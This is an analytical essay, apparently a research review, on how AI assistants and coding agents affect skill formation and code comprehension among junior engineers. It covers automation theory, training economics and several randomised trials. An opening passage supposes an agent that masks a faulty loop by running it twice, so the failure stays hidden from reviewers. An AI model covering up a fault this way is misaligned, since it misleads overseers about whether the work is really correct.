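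Suppose an agent wrote the faulty loop. A current agent would rarely make such a simple mistake, but the loop can stand in for a subtler one. The code looks plausible and passes the test with one cancellation, so a reviewer is more likely to recognise the mistake if they have made it themselves.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the failure is beyond control. An agent told about the stray reminder might just run the loop twice. That works for up to three cancellations in a row, but with four, one patient still gets a text. The complaints would stop until a doctor fell ill and the clinic canceled a whole morning of appointments.

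Parts of Bainbridge's argument don't carry over to software. A plant operator may have only seconds to act and can't check a fast computer's decisions in real time, whereas a code reviewer can take an hour, run more tests, or ask another agent to look for faults. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Reviewing page after page of mostly correct code may be similar, but reading code is a more active task than watching a dial. The paper is a short argument based on examples and earlier studies, with no estimate of how quickly skills fade.

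Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A software team could likewise keep some bugs for juniors to fix without an agent. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A firm that makes this investment pays juniors to spend hours on work an agent could do immediately.

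### How juniors pay for their training

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm that pays to teach someone skills useful to other employers risks losing that person to a rival. Most of what a junior engineer learns is useful to other employers. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano argues that firms got around this problem by having juniors do useful work while they learned. For example, a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, which covers the associate's salary during the training.

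Suppose a junior costs the clinic's software supplier $80,000 a year, with $60,000 going to pay and $20,000 to a senior engineer's time for teaching and review. The junior does routine work worth $50,000 each year, plus harder work worth $15,000 in the first year and $50,000 in the second. The firm loses $15,000 in the first year and gains $20,000 in the second, so the training pays for itself over the two years, with $5,000 left over.

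Then an agent can do the same routine work for $10,000 a year. The firm won't value the junior's routine work at more than that, and the result depends on whether agents also make the harder work more valuable:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before agents | −$15,000 | +$20,000 | +$5,000 |
| Agents take over the routine work | −$55,000 | −$20,000 | −$75,000 |
| They also double the value of the harder work | −$40,000 | +$30,000 | −$10,000 |
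| They triple it | −$25,000 | +$80,000 | +$55,000 |

Even in the last case, the firm recovers its money only if the junior stays for the second year, when a rival could offer much better pay.

Garicano and Rayo analyse this bargain mathematically in *Training in the Age of AI*. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes their result as a race between a floor and a ceiling. AI raises both the floor, which is the least a junior must know to be useful, and the ceiling, which is what a fully trained person can produce. Their "expertise leverage ratio" is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number *e*, about 2.72, the career is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

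A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* can come from. A fully trained engineer produces 1 unit a year. Trainees are unpaid, but can leave at any time and earn whatever they are able to produce. To keep them until they graduate after *T* years, the firm has to pass on its knowledge slowly enough that leaving never pays. At an interest rate *r*, a trainee's output after *t* years can then be at most

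e^(−r(T − t)).

If training lasts for time *T* and the discount rate is *r*, the trainee's work is worth *T* × e^(−rT) to the firm at the start of training, which is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. The firm therefore does best by teaching newcomers enough at first to produce 1/*e*, or about 37%, of a full engineer's output, and teaching the rest gradually. This plan still works if AI can do less than 37% of what a full engineer does. If AI can do more, trainees have to start at a higher level, which leaves the firm less knowledge to exchange for work and makes the training shorter.

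If an engineer produces $150,000 of value with AI, and a novice in the same field who can barely outperform AI produces $50,000, the ratio is 3, which is above the threshold. If better AI raises the novice's figure to $70,000 and the engineer's stays the same, the ratio falls to about 2.1. The career may still survive, but its survival is no longer guaranteed under the model, and further advances in AI could make the career collapse.

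The bargain can also survive if training is paid for in another way. Kellogg Insight mentions agreements in which juniors accept lower pay for longer after training, and government grants or loans. Singapore already refunds firms up to 90% of wage costs for certified training, according to Silicon Continent. Universities could also bring students above the floor before firms hire them, which would move the cost to the students.

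Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, finds that automation can reduce how much skill juniors acquire even if every junior still gets a job. In Ide's model, juniors pick up the skill of the expert they work for. Suppose there are 120 juniors and each expert needs four, so the best 30 experts train all of them. If automation cuts each expert's need to three, the same juniors spread across the best 40 experts, and the extra ten are less skilled than the original 30. Output rises immediately because machines do more of the work and more experts are active, but juniors learn from less skilled experts on average. Juniors would pay to work with the best experts if they could, but they have no savings and can't borrow, because lenders can't seize skills as collateral. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable.

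Some evidence from software suggests that mentors matter this much. Ide cites Emanuel and colleagues, who used office closures and later return-to-office rules at a Fortune 500 firm to compare young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues with those who didn't. Engineers who sat near them received more feedback and later wrote better code. In Ide's model, the damage disappears if AI saves experts enough supervision time for the best ones to take on more juniors, or if it creates new tasks that need people. Ide thinks the early evidence on hiring fits displacement better.

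Fixing the borrowing problem might not be enough. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) assumes that workers can borrow freely and markets work perfectly, and still finds that automating junior tasks can lower long-run output. The danger is greatest when AI is only slightly cheaper than a junior. Suppose junior work accounts for 40% of the value produced, so that juniors earn 40 and seniors 60. If senior pay is 20 years away and worth two-thirds as much today, the career is worth 80. Under the paper's formulas, automation that lowers junior pay to 36 raises senior pay to about 64.4. The value of the career then falls to 78.9, and fewer people enter it. A much cheaper technology that lowers junior pay to 20 raises senior pay to 95.2 and the value of the career to 83.5.

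Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) show in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* that the same cheap technology can lead to opposite outcomes. Experienced people may use it to create new work, which gives juniors more to learn from, or firms may automate entry-level work and the economy may fall into what they call a "human-capital trap". No single firm has much reason to prevent the trap, because each firm's decisions barely affect how much the whole workforce learns.

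These models show what could happen under stated assumptions, and none was built on data about coding agents. Asriyan and colleagues tested their model against data on industrial robots in the United States. Industries where robots took over mainly junior tasks lost more jobs, and pay in those industries began to rise more steeply with age. Robots did not affect how engineers learn to debug, so this evidence supports the argument about pay more than the argument about skill.

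### Would beginners just learn at a higher level?

Optimists reply that compilers took over the work of writing machine instructions, which early programmers had done themselves. Later beginners started with languages such as Python, skipped most of what their predecessors had practised, and went on to build far larger systems. Perhaps beginners who start with agents will likewise skip practising loops and spend their time on design.

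Economic incentives support part of this reply. Autor and Thompson argue again in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that losing the simpler tasks can make expertise more valuable. If they are right, beginners have a stronger reason to acquire it. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that high-level judgement will stay valuable but warns that losing routine work could undermine the way people develop it. In that case, the stronger incentive would not be enough to help beginners become experts.

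The comparison with compilers holds for knowledge that people need only for writing code. Mayr divides programming knowledge into application (how to implement something), structure (why it works) and procedure (how to debug and verify it), and thinks AI can speed up application much more easily than the other two. An engineer who forgets the command that removes an item from a list is hardly worse off if an agent can always supply it.

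Agents could also give beginners more practice at design. Juniors used to wait years to design a system, but agents can build prototypes so quickly that even a new junior can try out designs on the clinic's staff. This gives them practice with feedback, which beginners need according to both theories of learning. But agents can't speed up the feedback on design mistakes that take much longer to appear, such as a database that fails when the clinic opens a second branch.

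The comparison with compilers fails because compilers changed the language beginners wrote in but still left them to work out each step, run the program, see it fail and find out why. Writing a loop in Python teaches this as well as writing machine instructions did. A beginner who tells an agent to "leave out cancelled appointments" and gets a working program may do none of this. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) similarly argues that earlier automation often displaced particular tasks but left people other ways into an occupation, whereas AI often takes over the entry-level work through which people learn.

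The case for learning at a higher level would be much stronger if agents became as reliable as compilers, or if other agents caught nearly all their mistakes. Until then, a beginner who skips learning about loops may still be responsible for finding the error that sent the 9:30 patient a stray reminder.

### Predictions to test

Experiments can test the claims about learning behind these arguments, although they can't run for a whole career. If the generation effect dominates, people who get solutions from AI should finish sooner but then do worse without it, particularly at debugging, which they didn't practice. The gap should remain a week later, because desirable difficulties are supposed to improve retention. If cognitive load matters more, complete beginners who study an AI's explanations should do at least as well as those who struggle alone.

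Cognitive load theory also predicts that AI's effect will turn from positive to negative as prior knowledge rises, so researchers need to test participants' prior knowledge beforehand or they could miss a large effect. With the effect sizes that Tetzlaff and colleagues found, a study with equal numbers of beginners and advanced learners would show an average benefit from high support of only about 0.04, even though the support helped the beginners and harmed the advanced learners.

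Both theories predict that people who ask the AI for explanations will learn more than people who paste in its code. But diligent people may be more likely to ask for explanations, so a convincing experiment would randomly assign how people use AI, not just whether they can use it.

If Bainbridge is right, people who learned with AI doing the work will miss more faults in an agent's code than people who learned without it, even when they are allowed to use AI to look for them. If the compiler comparison holds, they will find just as many, or they will be better at framing problems and designing systems because they have practised it more. Testing debugging alone can't detect that improvement, so an experiment would also have to give participants a request like the clinic's and judge what they decide to build.

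## A randomised trial of developers learning a new library

In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin published a trial that tested some of these predictions on working developers. They asked 52 people to write two small programs with a Python library that none had used before, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The developers who had used the assistant scored well below the others and hadn't clearly finished the programs sooner.

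### The tasks and the quiz

The library, Trio, is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits. If the clinic's messaging service takes a second to confirm each text, a program that sends 200 reminders one after another takes 200 seconds. With Trio, the program can start sending all 200 and wait for the confirmations together. The programmer starts these jobs inside a "nursery", a block of code that the program leaves only when every job in it has ended.

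The first task was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. The second was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Each came with starter code and a short explanation of the Trio concepts it needed, like the tutorial a new employee might get for a company's internal library. Participants had at most 35 minutes for both tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. Both groups could search the web. The AI group also had a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked.

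The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, covering seven concepts from the tasks. There were three types of question:

- Conceptual questions asked how Trio works. One example is what happens to a parent task when a job it started fails with an error that no code handles. (Trio cancels the other jobs and passes the error up, so one bad phone number could stop the rest of the clinic's reminders.)
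- Code-reading questions showed a program and asked what it would do, such as when each job starts and finishes.
- Debugging questions showed a faulty program, such as one that opens a nursery incorrectly, and asked what was wrong.

Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code because they didn't want to penalise syntax errors that a web search or an AI could easily correct.

### What the quiz found

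The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The effect size was 0.738, so the average AI user scored below about 77% of the group without AI. The p-value was 0.01, so if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one trial in a hundred.

Both the paper and Anthropic describe the result as "17% lower", meaning the 17 percentage points between 67% and 50%. The AI group's score was about 25% lower than the other group's. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's chart shows the group without AI at about 65%, which fits the smaller figure better.

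Whether the gap is 15 or 17 percentage points matters less than the uncertainty around either figure. The published effect size implies a standard deviation of about 5.6 points out of 27. With 26 people in each group, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 7.3 points, or 4 to 27 percentage points.

The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.391). But four of the 26 people without AI reached the 35-minute limit before finishing the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. The average for the group without AI therefore understates the time they would have needed, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI saved time.

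The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code reading, as the generation effect would predict. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI. Of the twelve participants who finished both tasks without an error, ten had AI.

Some of these errors were typing mistakes that taught nobody much. Others depended on how Trio works. Suppose a developer wants the clinic's program to pause for a second before each text:

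```
async def remind(patient):
    trio.sleep(1)
    send_text(patient)
```

In asynchronous Python, `trio.sleep(1)` only prepares a pause, and the program needs `await trio.sleep(1)` to carry it out. If a developer leaves out `await`, the program doesn't pause, and Python warns that the call "was never awaited". Working out what the warning means teaches the developer one of the concepts on the quiz, but a developer who gets correct code from GPT-4o never sees the warning.

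Participants seem to have been partly aware of the difference. The group without AI rated their learning higher, while the AI group found the tasks easier. Several AI users wrote afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention to Trio, and one admitted becoming "lazy" about reading the introduction and examples.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by what they asked for and how often:

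| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Had the AI repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
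| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The table covers 24 of the 26 AI users. The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. If the patterns caused these scores, developers could use AI without scoring lower on the quiz, as long as they asked it about concepts or had it explain its code. Shen drew similar advice from the study, telling Scientific American that people should use AI to deepen cognitive effort rather than to avoid that effort.

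But Shen and Tamkin randomised only who could use AI, and the AI users chose how to use it. Eighteen of them had already used asyncio, the standard Python library for asynchronous programming. Someone who knows asyncio already understands what `await` does, and may need to ask only how Trio differs before writing the code alone. That person would probably do well on the quiz whatever they asked the AI. People who are confused are more likely to paste in one error message after another, so confusion could explain both the debugging requests and the average score of 24%. Anthropic acknowledges that this part of the analysis doesn't show that the patterns caused the scores.

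The groups are also tiny. The 86% is the average of two people, so one person's lucky guesses could have raised it a lot. Given how widely individual scores varied, chance alone would produce a gap of about 30 points between the highest and lowest averages in six groups of these sizes. The actual gap was 62 points, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it, but the comparison can't separate the effect of a pattern from the effect of the kind of person who adopts it.

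The blogger jenniferplusplus, in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, points out that the people who used AI for debugging took the longest and met many errors, yet scored lowest. If time and errors produced learning, they should have done well. But Shen and Tamkin attribute learning only to the errors that people resolve themselves. The people who asked AI only about concepts also met many errors, but they fixed them alone and averaged 65%.

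In the recordings, nine AI users pasted the AI's code into their programs, nine retyped it from the chat window, four did some of each, and four mostly wrote their own. Those who retyped the code took about as long as people without AI, and scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted it. This suggests that people benefit from working out the code themselves, and that retyping it is not enough.

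In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke calculates that the AI users were 25% faster if those who retyped the AI's code are excluded, and thinks the lack of a significant time saving is weak evidence about people who paste it. That is plausible, but the comparison is no longer randomised if it drops slow typists from the AI group and keeps them in the control group.

### Would it hold for junior engineers at work?

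Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience, 19 had four to six, and four had three or less. Those years may include study and hobbies, so some could still have been junior in their jobs. But they all used Python at least weekly. The trial therefore shows how fairly experienced programmers learn an unfamiliar tool, which is only part of what a new graduate has to learn.

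The effect on real beginners could be larger or smaller. Cognitive load theory predicts that they would benefit more from an AI's explanations, but people who can barely read the code may be more tempted to paste it in. *Opinionated Read*, a blog post about the trial, claims that the least experienced developers worked much faster with AI without learning less. That group contained only four people, two with AI and two without, so we can conclude almost nothing from the lack of a significant difference in their scores. At every level of experience, the average score was higher without AI.

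The trial was also an unusual learning situation because participants were told to hurry. They knew that a quiz would follow, but they received $150 whatever they scored, and most would probably never need Trio again. One AI user wrote that the time limit had pushed them to prioritise getting code working over building a mental model. The median AI user finished in 19 minutes and, given a reason, could have spent the remaining 16 minutes studying the library.

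Shen and Tamkin accept that participants had less incentive to learn than they would have in a real job. But they argue that junior developers face deadlines and pressure from their employers, and may respond as the participants did. The result applies most directly to a junior who has to finish quickly and gets no credit for understanding the code. An engineer who expects to maintain the program for two years has more reason to ask the AI how the code works.

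According to jenniferplusplus, the groups differed too much to support any conclusion about AI. The control group worked in an unfamiliar interview platform, apparently without code completion, so in effect the trial compared developers with tools to developers without them. The last of the four pilots provides some evidence for this. Only 60% of participants without AI finished both tasks, because several struggled with ordinary Python, such as formatting text. The quiz gap was very large (d = 1.7), although the pilot had only 20 participants. Shen and Tamkin then added hints on Python syntax, and the gap fell to 0.738 in the main trial.

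However, we would expect stress and poor tools to lower scores, and the group without AI, which had to put up with both, scored higher. Perhaps the awkward platform made these developers look at Trio more closely than they would have in their usual editor. If so, developers who work without AI but with good tools might learn less than the trial suggests, and AI would reduce learning by less than it appears to.

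The same blogger does not believe the 17-point drop, arguing that an effect that large would be obvious in everyday life. But the quiz covered only Trio, a library that participants had first encountered within the previous hour. A developer could forget or never learn much about Trio without becoming a noticeably worse programmer.

The study also didn't test what participants remembered later. Another blogger, smbadiwe, argues that a quiz straight after a 35-minute exercise measures short-term retention, whereas skill forms through weeks or months of repeated practice. Anthropic also says the study leaves open whether an immediate quiz predicts long-term skill. The gap could fade as people use the library again, or it could grow if those who understood it better at the start go on to learn faster. In a later experiment by Bergh and Vassar, students who had worked without AI scored higher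 on both an immediate quiz and a delayed one.

The trial's chat window looks dated now that most engineers who use AI heavily work with agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more. Several participants spent minutes composing a single question and rereading the instructions, and that effort, which agents reduce, may have taught them something. Anthropic also expects the effects of agents to be "more pronounced". This is a reasonable guess, but the trial couldn't test it. The separate experiment by Balepur and colleagues on code written by agents is more direct evidence.

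Goedecke wonders whether a stronger model than GPT-4o would have caused users fewer problems. A stronger model could have explained Trio better, but GPT-4o could already write correct code for both tasks. Delegating to a stronger model would have spared users even more of the errors they might have learned from.

Goedecke's more interesting objection is that AI users may learn more overall if they learn 75% as much from each task but finish twice as many. They would break even by finishing a third more tasks. In this trial, the AI group scored about 75% as high as the other group but was only about 9% faster, so extra tasks wouldn't have made up the difference. With a fast agent they might, if learning adds up from task to task. But ten features that a developer hands over without reading the code may all leave the same gap in their knowledge.

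Smbadiwe raises two further points that bear on what firms should do. The trial didn't compare AI with human help, though a junior who gets stuck at work can usually ask a colleague. Shen and Tamkin list this comparison as a question for future research. The quiz may also have tested skills that matter less as AI improves, just as long division mattered less once everyone had a calculator. It is hard to argue this about reading and debugging while people still review agents' code. But a developer who learned less about nurseries might have learned more about choosing a design, or about when to distrust an AI, and the quiz would not have measured that.

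### Keeping people away from AI

This kind of trial is hard to run because participants may use AI even when told not to. In the first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group did so. Shen and Tamkin gave stricter warnings in the second pilot, which had 107 participants, but about a quarter still used AI. Some also used it for the quiz. The researchers then moved to a different recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

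This kind of cheating usually makes the measured effect smaller than the real one. If the true averages are 67% without AI and 50% with it, the gap is 17 points. If a quarter of the no-AI group secretly uses AI during the tasks and learns as little as the AI group, the no-AI average falls to about 63% and the gap shrinks to 13 points. If people also cheat on the quiz, the scores hardly measure learning. The main trial is more convincing than many because the researchers had recordings for 51 of the 52 participants.

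Trials of learning could also be skewed if the developers who rely most on AI decline to join because they might be assigned to the no-AI group. The remaining participants would be people who depend on AI less. METR (2026) reported in February that more and more developers were declining to join its productivity experiment because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made AI's benefit look smaller than it was.

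### Later experiments

Some later studies have found the same pattern in other tasks, but others haven't. In the experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available to some of them, then alone again. The researchers randomly varied whether people could ask an AI for help and how much each request cost. Between the first and last rounds, scores rose by 1.95 for people with no AI, by 1.66 when help was expensive, and by 1.32 when it was cheap.

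This order is consistent with the idea that easy help reduces learning. But the evidence for a difference between easy help and no AI was weak (t = 1.30), and it passed even a lenient threshold of p < 0.10 only because the researchers tested for a change in one direction. Testing for a change in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.19, so this result alone adds little to the case against AI.

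*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) used a task closer to programming and found no effect on comprehension. Participants studied pieces of code with or without AI and then answered four questions about each after losing access to it. They averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without (p = .982). AI users were 11.2% slower on a reaction-time test that measures mental workload, and they remained slower during the quiz.

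The two results are compatible. Both groups in this experiment were reading code to understand it, and Shen and Tamkin also found their smallest gap in code reading. The questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since participants got full marks on about half the tasks. The researchers conclude only that they found no evidence that AI helped. Still, the result is evidence against any general claim that AI users understand less code. The harm may depend on whether the AI takes over the work that people would otherwise learn from.

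### Giving up sooner

Shen and Tamkin attribute the lower scores to missed practice. Another possibility is that people who have just had instant answers are less willing to persist without them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. The first two trials used fraction problems, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

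In the first trial, all participants worked through 12 problems of increasing difficulty, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solution to each problem, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor answering wrongly affected their pay.

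| Trial | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI at any point | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI at any point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to make sure everyone could handle basic fractions, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. In all, the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left more weak participants among the AI users.

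They fixed this in the second trial by testing everyone on easy fractions before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions from the pretest and removed it at the same point as the AI, so both groups lost something. The difference in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping fell to 3 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.239). In the reading trial, both differences were significant.

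The evidence that AI use reduces later performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up. Skipping also explains at most about half of the loss in all three trials. In the second, the AI group's solve rate was 6 points lower and its skip rate was 3 points higher, so even if the group had solved every extra problem it skipped, half the gap would remain. The rest of the loss comes from people who tried and got the answer wrong.

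Liu and colleagues treat skipping a problem as a measure of motivation, independent of ability. That seems too strong, because someone who has copied 11 answers has had less practice, so they find the next problem harder and have more reason to skip it. Skipping may reflect less willingness to try, less ability, or both.

As in the Trio trial, results varied with how people used the AI. In the second fractions trial, 61% of the people given the AI said they mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the control group. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the AI, and solved 89%.

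That last figure is a reason for caution about the six patterns in the Trio trial. The people who ignored the AI solved 12 points more than the control group, although both had practised without it. AI can't have caused that difference, and luck is unlikely to explain one so large. The people who chose to ignore the AI were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups hadn't differed significantly on the pretest. The same kind of self-selection could explain much of the gap between Shen and Tamkin's delegators and the people who asked questions.

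Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might reduce persistence. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect problems to take less time, so working alone feels slower and harder than before. They also miss the chance to find out what they can manage without help, and may give up on problems they could have solved. The trials didn't test either explanation. They also don't show whether the effect lasts, because participants attempted the final problems immediately after losing the AI, following a session of about 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues leave open whether an AI that gave hints instead of answers would avoid reducing persistence.

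If the effect carries over to programming, it should harm debugging most. A fraction problem takes a minute or two, but an engineer may have to spend an afternoon on a fault like the clinic's duplicate reminders, with no sign of progress for the first few hours. But nobody in these trials wrote any code, and Shen and Tamkin's quiz measured what developers knew about Trio, not how long they would keep working on a bug. To connect the two findings, researchers would need to give developers a hard fault after a period of working with or without AI and record when they give up.

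## Experiments on understanding code that an AI agent wrote

Code comprehension is the ability to say what a particular piece of code does, why, and what a change to it would do. A developer can know a programming language well without understanding their own program in this way. For example, someone who understands loops may not know that the clinic's reminder system checks for opt-outs only once, when the patient books. Shen and Tamkin tested general knowledge, so they could give everyone the same quiz about Trio. Testing people on their own code requires different questions for each person.

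Until recently, researchers rarely tested how well people understood code they had written themselves. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) looked through a catalogue of 95 comprehension experiments and found none that did. Language models have made such tests easier to run, because a model can read each participant's program and write questions about it within minutes.

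### Building a game with an agent or a chatbot

Balepur and colleagues asked 54 computing students to build a web game called zic-zac-zoe. It resembles tic-tac-toe, but the board is five squares by five, players place two symbols per turn, and a player wins by filling a row or column. Students had 50 minutes and didn't know that they would answer questions about their code afterward.

Balepur and colleagues randomly gave each student one of two AI tools, both running on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files, summarised its changes, and let the student accept or reject each one. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only generic snippets of a few lines, so students had to write the game themselves or adapt the snippets. The researchers chose a restricted chatbot over a ban on AI because participants often ignore bans. The experiment therefore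 doesn't show how either tool compares with working alone.

Agent users finished faster, and their games met more of the 15 requirements. Daniel Vaughan's summary of Balepur and colleagues puts their lead at 35 percentage points. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Agent users did much worse (d above 0.80):

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users | d |
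| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Across the four rows, agent users averaged about 67% and chatbot users 84%. The largest gap is on the second question, where guessing would give 50%. The gap on the purpose of the code is more worrying, because the second question mainly tests memory, and an engineer rarely needs to know which of two equivalent snippets is in the program. The groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is closest to what maintenance requires. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the game behaved without knowing the code.

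Agent users also had more code to understand, with a main file averaging 125 lines compared with 83 for chatbot users. Among agent users, those with shorter files scored higher, so program length may explain part of the gap.

Finally, students had 20 minutes to extend their own game. They had to add a rule that taking all four corners wins, colour the symbols and build a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot. After adjustment for background knowledge, students who had used the agent earlier scored about 4 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval runs from −16 to +24, so the experiment found no clear difference.

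### What finished work reveals about a beginner

Before the game, every student took a 12-question quiz on web programming. Balepur and colleagues used it to ask whether background knowledge mattered equally with both tools. They fitted the equation

score = b₀ + b₁ × chatbot + b₂ × background + b₃ × chatbot × background,

where "chatbot" is 1 for chatbot users and 0 for agent users. For agent users, the terms containing "chatbot" disappear, so b₂ alone shows how much the score rises with background knowledge. For chatbot users, the rise is b₂ + b₃.

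Among chatbot users, background knowledge made a clear difference to the accuracy of the first game. It made no detectable difference among agent users, nearly all of whom did well. In both groups, though, students with more background knowledge scored higher on comprehension, so the agent let novices submit games as good as those of stronger students without giving them the same understanding.

This is a problem for anyone who judges beginners by finished work. A teacher who marked only the agent users' games could not have told which students knew web programming. Mentors in Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with open-source projects, have had the same problem. One mentor interviewed for *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) chose an applicant with a convincing proposal who turned out not to know how to run basic commands. Asking beginners about their work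 helps only if they answer the questions themselves. Another mentor asked contributors to explain a change and received an AI-generated reply.

However, the game was easy for the agent. A task that agents often get wrong might still separate strong students from weak ones, because the students would have to notice and correct the mistakes.

Balepur and colleagues also used a statistical model to explain why agent users, who began the extension with better games, didn't do clearly better on it. The model divides the 4-point difference into three parts:

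- Better starting code added about 18 points.
- Lower comprehension took away about 20.
- Everything else added about 6, which could easily be chance.

Agent users' small advantage reverses once the analysis controls for the accuracy of the first game. Without the 18 points from better starting code, they would have been about 14 points behind.

That reversal is weaker evidence than the comprehension gap. The researchers randomly assigned the tools, but not the accuracy of the first game. A chatbot user whose game was as good as a typical agent user's had written most of it themselves, and was probably more able or more determined than average. Comparing students with equally good games therefore favours the chatbot group. The statistical model adjusts for scores on the background quiz, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't capture every difference in ability.

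### Pasted prompts and unread edits

Students used the agent in different ways, and some habits went with better comprehension than others. Each student can appear in several rows:

| What agent users did | Students | Average comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked the agent to explain the code | 6 | 64% |
| Copied the requirements into the prompt | 25 | 65% |
| Reported errors for the agent to fix | 5 | 69% |
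| Described the change in terms of the code | 9 | 74% |
| Accepted edits automatically by sending another prompt | 6 | 62% |
| Accepted all edits at once | 20 | 66% |
| Rejected or rewrote edits | 15 | 66% |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 78% |

Copied requirements made up 79% of prompts. Balepur and colleagues say that students who copied had the lowest comprehension, but the six who asked for explanations scored slightly lower still. In the Trio trial, people who asked for explanations did well. Perhaps Balepur's students asked for them because they were already confused, though six people are too few to tell.

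Background knowledge explains some of the pattern. The students who accepted edits automatically had scored 60% on the background quiz, and those who reviewed them file by file had scored 71%. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but the students chose their own habits, so other differences between them may also contribute. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average of 84%.

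*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, 2025) found a similar association among people using GitHub Copilot on an existing program. Compared with participants with lower comprehension, those with higher comprehension went back 4.7 times as often to inspect code they had just written.

Students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment realised that they understood less with the agent, but still preferred it to the chatbot. When asked how much they would like each tool for a new task, even the chatbot group rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7. The option to switch between them scored 4.1. One student who used the agent rarely reviewed its changes, despite expecting this to be harmful in the long run.

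### Tests with the code in view

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) studied 69 people: 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each person did one task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes per task. One task was to add scoring and a list of top results to the game Snake. Afterwards, an OpenAI model wrote questions about each person's code, and the researchers removed those that were trivial or made no sense. Participants could reread their code while answering, as developers can at work, but couldn't use AI or the web.

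The median participant completed 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it, but the median share of correct answers fell from 100% without AI to 87.5% with it. The odds of a correct answer were 0.58 times as high with AI (interval 0.38 to 0.91). Someone who would otherwise answer 90% correctly would therefore answer about 84% correctly with AI. Across all participants, the share of correct answers fell by an average of 6 percentage points.

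That is much smaller than the 17-point gap among the students in Balepur and colleagues' study, as we would expect if part of the students' gap came from memory. But the tools and tasks also differed, and many people without AI answered everything correctly, which could hide a larger effect.

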